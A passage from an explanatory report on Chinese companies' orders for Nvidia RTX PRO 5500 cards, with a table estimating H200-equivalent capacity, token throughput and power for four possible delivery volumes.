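A company that received too many cards might not lose money. It could resell them, as ByteDance did with spare H20s, or rent out the extra capacity through its cloud business. A clause in Tansun's contract might make reselling harder. If Nvidia carries out an audit, Tansun must help provide copies of its customers' contracts, with the customers' consent. Nvidia may want these records to show the US government where its cards have gone.

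The orders are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies want far more cards than Nvidia can supply, but they are an unreliable measure of how many. Real demand could be well under the ten million reported in December and still be several times the likely supply.

### What the deliveries would amount to

Each RTX PRO 5500 has 29% of the memory bandwidth of an H200 (1,398 GB/s compared with 4,800 GB/s). The table uses this ratio to convert four possible fleets into equivalent numbers of H200s. It also shows how many tokens each fleet could process at a rough rate of 2,000 a second per card.

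| RTX PRO 5500s | Equivalent in H200s | Tokens per day | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (the three companies' orders) | about 874,000 | 518 trillion | 1,800 megawatts |
| 700,000 (one buyer's projection to the end of 2027) | about 204,000 | 121 trillion | 420 megawatts |
| 300,000 (10 percent of the three companies' orders) | about 87,000 | 52 trillion | 180 megawatts |
| 60,000 (about 1 percent of all Chinese orders) | about 17,500 | 10 trillion | 36 megawatts |

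The equivalent number of H200s would be similar or somewhat higher for processing prompts and generating video, but lower for models too large for one card.

The 60,000 cards arriving by early March would do little to ease the shortage. They would be shared among all Chinese customers, and their combined bandwidth would be less than that of the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. But they would be enough for the companies to adapt their software, test the card with real users and start moving some smaller models to it.

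A fleet of 300,000 cards could handle over 40 percent of the traffic ByteDance reported in March, but ByteDance would have to share it with Alibaba and Tencent, and ByteDance's traffic was still growing fast. Even 700,000 cards, the highest delivery estimate, would give all Chinese customers combined only about two-thirds of the bandwidth of the 300,000 H200s that Washington has approved for these three companies.
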